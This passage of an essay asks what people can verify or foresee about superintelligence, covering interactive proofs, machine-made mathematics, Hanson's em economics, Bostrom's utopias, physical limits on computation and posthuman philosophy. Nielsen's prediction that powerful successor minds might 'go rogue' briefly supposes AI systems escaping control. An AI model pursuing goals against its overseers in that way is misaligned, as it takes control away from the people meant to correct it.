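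1. The prover leaves the first variable open and sends a short formula, *p*(*x*), which is supposed to give the sum over the other 49 for any value *x* of the first. The checker confirms that *p*(0) + *p*(1) equals the claimed total.
2. The checker picks a random number *r* and asks the prover to justify *p*(*r*). If the prover lied about *p*, the false formula agrees with the true one for at most three values of *r*, so the prover almost certainly has another false total to defend.
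3. They do the same for each of the other variables. After 50 rounds every variable has a fixed value, and the checker calculates the original formula once to see whether it matches the prover's last claim.

The chance that a false total passes is at most 150 in 10²⁰. The checker has done 50 short tests and one calculation instead of a million billion additions. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, showed that interactive proofs work for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out who would win with perfect play in many board games of limited length. A weak player could therefore become practically certain that White wins from some position without knowing how.

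In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a prover can convince a checker of any theorem with a reasonably short proof while teaching the checker nothing except that the theorem is true. So people might one day have excellent reasons to believe a superintelligence's claims even if they could never follow its reasoning. But these methods work only for claims that people can state exactly, so they can't yet confirm that a plan is safe or good for people.

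Outside mathematics, people sometimes use experiments to verify things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. But trials are slower and less certain than checking a proof in Lean, and they can miss harms that appear only after they end.

### When results arrive faster than people can absorb them

Tao has pointed to a mismatch between the speeds at which AI can generate proofs, software can verify them, and people can digest them. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) takes up this mismatch and the question of what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

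Suppose mathematicians can understand 100 machine-made results a year, and machines produce 700. After ten years, people will understand 1,000 of the 7,000 results, or one in seven. If output instead starts at 700 a year and doubles every year, the ten-year total is about 716,000, and people will understand about one in 700. They understand the same 1,000 results either way, which is more than they would have had without the machines. Human understanding can therefore grow while the share of results people understand falls, and people may do well if they can pick the results that matter most.

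Picking becomes harder when results depend on one another. If each relies on the one before, nobody can fully understand the newest without working through the whole chain. OpenAI's sign error, which brought down two other manuscripts, is a small example of how such chains also spread mistakes. Lean can stop mistakes from spreading, but it doesn't shorten the chain for a reader.

AI could also raise the number of results people can digest by explaining proofs as well as writing them. Klainerman already uses it to explain papers and check calculations, and he looks forward to searching for the concepts behind finished machine proofs. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on his blog Persiflage, Calegari similarly expects that people who do mathematics for the sake of understanding will have much to look forward to.

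But AI may also reduce the number of people who can digest proofs. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) argues that writing a proof is an irreplaceable step in understanding it, so mathematicians who leave the writing to AI will understand less. Klainerman worries that doctoral students can now get results without developing the understanding their training was meant to give them. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a written proof used to be good evidence that its author understood it, so their teachers may not notice. In the model of cumulative culture, a group with too few learners loses skills even if each learner is as able as before.

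Chess and Go players have a stronger reason to learn from machines than mathematicians do. Tournament rules forbid them to consult a computer during a game, so a machine's idea is useless to them until they can apply it themselves. A mathematician can cite a verified theorem without understanding its proof, and an engineer can use a machine's design without understanding how it works. People in such fields will keep up their understanding only if they value it or somebody requires it.

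Even with time and effort, they may not succeed. Mathematicians have had fifty years to simplify the four-color proof. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a version that cut the list of arrangements to 633, but it still needs a computer.

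## Attempts to describe the world after superintelligence

Mathematicians can examine a machine's proof, but anyone describing the world after superintelligence has to do so before that world exists. If people can't conceive of it at all, their descriptions should fail, either by being too general to rule anything out or by describing the present with better machines.

### Ordinary economics with copied minds

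In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and cheaply run a working model of it, called an "em", on a computer. An em has the mental habits of the person scanned, but its owner can copy it or run it at a different speed. From this one change, Hanson uses existing theories to work out what the rest of the world would be like.

Hanson explains how he derives em wages in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from before the book came out. If factories can make computers for ems quickly, the wage for a job falls to the sum of three costs: running the hardware, training an em for the job (divided by the number of trained copies), and getting two productive ems to compete for it. Suppose the hardware costs $10,000 a year and training a lawyer costs $500,000. With a million copies, training adds 50 cents to the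 cost of each. If the wage were well above $10,000, somebody would be tempted to make more copies until it fell. In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the hardware cost.

The result depends on competitive markets and unrestricted copying, and Hanson accepts that strong global regulation could prevent it. The formula also ties wages to the price of hardware, which could stay high if chips or electricity were scarce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about human workers for a different reason. If AI adds labor much faster than the economy adds factories and roads, each extra worker produces less, and wages fall. That argument fails if physical capital grows as fast as labor. Hanson's argument doesn't depend on a shortage of capital, because competition from new copies is enough to hold wages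 down.

Another derivation uses only the speed of light and human reaction times. A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react, so a conversation feels natural if signals can make the round trip within that time. An em running at 1,000 times human speed reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, so two such ems can be at most 15 kilometers apart for their conversation to feel natural.

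| Speed of thought | Reaction time | Greatest distance for natural conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.0001 seconds | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 0.0000001 seconds | 15 m |

Hanson expects most ems to live in a few dense cities, partly for this reason. The same limits on distance would apply to any fast machine minds that need quick replies from one another. Minds that could work alone for long periods would have less reason to crowd together.

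These two results are substantive and describe a world unlike the present, but much of the book is less well supported. An Econlib review (2016) objects that Hanson often infers what ems will do from what people typically do, while also saying employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people. Employers would presumably pick humble workaholics with little personal life, so many of those inferences could be backward.

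Hanson also seems to have got the order of inventions wrong. He expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Experienced AI researchers had typically told him that their subfields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance in 20 years, a pace that implied two to four more centuries. By 2026 AI systems were doing research mathematics, but nobody had emulated a human brain. This mistake undermines his chapters on the love lives and religion of ems, which depend on minds being copied from people, but not his wage formula, which applies to any AI system that can do a job and that companies can copy freely.

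He also doesn't claim to predict far ahead. He extrapolates from earlier growth modes and expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. An em running at the typical speed would experience that as one or two thousand years.

### A life in which nobody needs to do anything

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would do if superintelligence went well and their efforts were no longer necessary. He distinguishes utopias by how many of today's constraints they remove:

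- In a shallow utopia, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, scarcity and sickness remain, but society handles them better.
- In a post-scarcity utopia there are plenty of goods, and in a post-work utopia nobody needs a job.
- In a post-instrumental utopia, nobody needs to do anything at all for the sake of its results.
- In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape almost anything at will, including their own bodies and minds.

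Bostrom calls losing one's job shallow redundancy. People without jobs can still exercise to stay healthy or study to learn a language. Under deep redundancy, they would no longer need to exercise or study, because a pill could make them fit and a machine could put the language straight into their brains.

Bostrom offers five defenses against a pointless life: pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, artificial purposes, and ties to other people and traditions. The Independent gives climbing Everest as an example of an artificial purpose, since nobody needs to do it. Its example of a tie to others is giving someone you love a gift you made by hand, which a machine couldn't do for you even though it could make a better object.

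*Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) points out that no level of technology can give everyone positional goods, such as first place in a contest.

Bostrom removes one constraint after another from ordinary life and asks which purposes are left. The steps are easy to follow, so people can evidently conceive of some features of such a world. But he keeps the people much as they are now. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) objects that he is satisfying the values of those who currently debate AI, and that anyone who lived for millions of years would probably feel differently about purpose. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* argues that such a world would mostly contain other kinds of mind, which Bostrom never considers.

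These are fair objections to the book as a forecast. His reasoning about purposes holds up better because it is conditional. If any beings want first place, or a gift from one particular friend, they want something that technology can't give to everyone. The argument doesn't establish whether they will want those things.

### What no machine can do

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind start instead from limits that would apply to any machine. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Even such a system couldn't send a signal faster than light or answer questions that no computation can answer. Experiments on living things or whole economies would still take time wherever simulations weren't accurate enough.

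Physicists can calculate some of these limits. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer using a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. If the computer erased just one bit for each position, it would need about 45 million years to go through them all.

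Even a limit that is certain to hold can rule out very little that anyone wants. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess, but they add that this may hardly matter, since programs already play extremely well with far less computation. The energy limit applies only to erasing information, and the ems in Hanson's book avoid most of that energy use by running on hardware that can reverse its steps.

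For the same reason, they say, it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure aging, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. That depends on how good an approximate solution can be, and for many problems the only way to learn that may be to find one and run it.

Genewein and colleagues also don't predict which social order would emerge. They think that minds that can be copied exactly and restarted from a backup could form a vast collective of nearly identical members, a market of specialists, or a simulated world whose inhabitants deal with the physical world mainly to get more computing power.

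Their most concrete forecast concerns the AI that already exists. If the computing cost of a fixed task keeps falling at least fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $240,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. The forecast doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable, but it does assume a recent trend will last a decade.

### Discoveries that nobody expects

Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to predict what others will discover with them. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and they thought only one, lithium-6, would add to the explosion. The other, lithium-7, also turned into tritium, a fuel for nuclear fusion. Yet experts in the same field had correctly calculated in 1946 that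 such a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere.

Nielsen, a physicist, also argues that nobody will ever invent most possible technologies, because there are too many combinations to explore. For example, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five components from 1,000. A machine that tried a million combinations a second would try them all in about three months, but it would need about 8 billion years to try every combination of ten. The technologies of a superintelligent world would therefore depend on which combinations its inhabitants chose to explore, and Nielsen thinks their ideas and institutions would guide that choice.

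Nielsen does make one prediction about posthuman minds. Even if they wiped out humanity, they would face their own version of the alignment problem, because more powerful successors might go rogue. The prediction assumes only that later minds can be more powerful and may have different goals. It would fail if a mind could reliably pass on its goals, but Nielsen expects every civilization to have to solve the problem repeatedly.

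### Minds that people would have to meet

The philosopher David Roden thinks we can't forecast what matters most about posthumans. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he treats humanity in a wide sense as a network that includes people, languages, machines and institutions. A part of this network becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to leave the network and function independently. AI at the time didn't qualify, because people had to build, maintain and power it.

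This definition does not specify what posthumans would be like. Roden suggests that some might not think in anything like sentences, so they would have no beliefs of the form "Lima is in Peru". Others might have no sense of being a single lasting self. Such a being might be unable to experience its life as going well or badly, and it is unclear how human ethics would apply to it.

In *Posthuman Life*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Roden finds no limit on how strange posthuman experience could be, and holds that the only way to learn whether a posthuman world is desirable is to create posthumans. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, he argues that nobody could infer the important features of the split between humans and posthumans before the process had run its course.

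People may be able to know some features of the world after superintelligence even if they have to wait to learn the details. Nobody can predict the weather in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, the speed of light would still limit how quickly posthumans could communicate.

A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1974 that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense.

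1. Creatures that have concepts have a language. Two sets of concepts are wholly different only if nothing in one language translates into the other.
2. To recognize some signals as a language, people need reason to think that some of them are true or false.
3. To say what would make a foreign sentence true, people have to use their own words. "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. That is already a translation.
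4. So any evidence that a creature has a language is also evidence that people can translate some of it.

Roden (2011), in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, answers that this shows at most that someone, not necessarily us, could in principle interpret posthumans. People who had altered their own minds might succeed where others failed. He doesn't think posthumans would be permanently beyond human understanding, because he rejects the idea of a fixed human essence that could set such a limit. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, also rejects theories that base being a subject on human experience or social practice, which casts doubt on Davidson's starting point.

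Thomas Nagel made a similar reply to Davidson in 1986. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine, and who could talk with adults about many things but would never understand general relativity. One of them who used Davidson's argument to conclude that no concepts lay beyond their reach would be wrong. Davidson's argument therefore counts against the possibility of a total failure of understanding, but people could understand a superintelligence's everyday conversation and not its reasons for acting.

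AI systems that learn from human writing at least begin with human languages. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", which holds that such systems can recombine human concepts but can't form basic new ones from raw data. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier is real and lasting, a superintelligence of this kind would think very fast, but with concepts people already have. Roden's worry would apply again if developers got past the barrier.

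### Outcomes that nobody can value beforehand

People who could describe the world after superintelligence might still be unable to say whether it was good. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul examines experiences, such as becoming a parent or a vampire, that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they want. The standard way to make a choice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. But people who have never been vampires don't know what it is like, so they can't assign it a value. In her example, the vampires all say they love it, but perhaps only because becoming vampires changed what they like.

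One reply is to treat the missing value as one more uncertainty. Someone who thinks a posthuman life is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100 can give it an expected value of 0. The arithmetic is valid, but the numbers have almost no basis. In Paul's example, people considering becoming vampires can at least ask vampires what it is like, but nobody has lived after superintelligence.

Her argument is about what it is like to live through an outcome. People can know that extinction and hunger are bad without experiencing them. Her argument therefore weakens confident claims that posthuman life would be wonderful or empty much more than it weakens warnings of familiar harms.

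Roden concludes, more boldly, that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, because they have an interest in evaluating posthumans and can't do so until posthumans exist. This is a poor reason to run an experiment that nobody can undo, since the answer might come too late to be useful.

### Two forecasts from the 1790s

Hanson writes that past forecasters could "at least dimly foresee" the social effects of disruptive technologies. A book by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, can be used to test this claim. He wrote *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794 while hiding from arrest, and its last chapter is about the future.

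Condorcet foresaw a good deal. He expected farmers to get more food from less land and medicine to keep lengthening life. Everyone would receive an education, women would have the same rights as men, and slavery would end. Funds based on the mathematics of life expectancy would support the old, widows and orphans, and Germany did introduce a national old-age pension in 1889. He also thought people would choose to have fewer children if population threatened to outrun food.

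But Condorcet did not mention railways or coal-fired factory towns in the chapter. He expected that wealth would become more equal once governments removed bad laws, that Europeans would give up conquest, and that war would fade away. Within 120 years, European states had divided up nearly all of Africa and begun the First World War.

Most of Condorcet's correct predictions concern institutions and values, which might seem the hardest things to foresee. But many of them were reforms that he supported and later generations fought for, so he was partly describing a program. The people who carried out that program had human minds like his, whereas superintelligent machines might not share people's aims. Historians also remember Condorcet partly because he was right so often, so his record may not be typical of forecasters.

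Thomas Malthus replied to him in 1798 that population could double every 25 years, while food production could at best grow by the same fixed amount in each period. By his calculation, Britain's population could grow from 7 million to 112 million in a century, but its food would support only 35 million. Great Britain had 37 million people in 1901. Most were far better off than their ancestors, partly because of imported grain, and families were getting smaller.

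Malthus was right that food was scarce, but wrong about how trade and parents would respond. Hanson makes an argument of the same form about ems, or emulated human brains, whose low wages he calls "Malthusian". Ems may have less chance of escaping low wages than humans did, because nobody has to raise a copied worker and its owner profits from making more. Smaller families would not raise em wages unless copying were limited.

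### How much can be inferred

The table grades what people can infer about a world after superintelligence.

| Feature | What people can say now | What the inference needs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Distance delays signals, and erasing information takes energy | No new physics | Strong, but it rules out little |
| Scarcity | Growth meets limits, and not everyone can come first | Minds that want more than they have | Strong that some remains, weak on what is scarce |
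| Selection | Minds that get copied more often become more common | Traits that pass to copies, and no central control of copying | Moderate |
| Conflict of interests | Minds with different goals compete for resources | More than one mind, with goals that clash | Moderate |
| Institutions | A list of possible forms | Needs and aims like today's | Weak |
| Values | What follows if minds want a particular thing | Knowledge of what they want | Weak |
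| Daily life | Almost nothing specific | Knowledge of their bodies, tools and tastes | Very weak |

Scarcity could return soon after a burst of growth. A one-kilogram machine that doubled its mass every month would weigh as much as the Earth in about seven years. An economy can produce more value without using more matter, but if machines multiplied at that pace, their owners would soon compete for land, energy and raw materials.

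Selection can also work quickly. Suppose half of all ems are willing to work without leisure, and their number grows by 10 percent a month relative to the rest. After four years they make up 99 percent of the population, even if nobody planned it. An authority that controlled copying could stop this in the first month, so the forecast depends on whether one exists, a political fact that can't be derived from biology and economics.

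The fate of humans is harder to infer than the behavior of the machines. Hanson says this is true of his own scenario because humans would be marginal to the em economy. He suggests they might live like today's retirees, who no longer earn wages but whom workers rarely kill or rob. Retirees, however, have votes, courts and working relatives to protect them.
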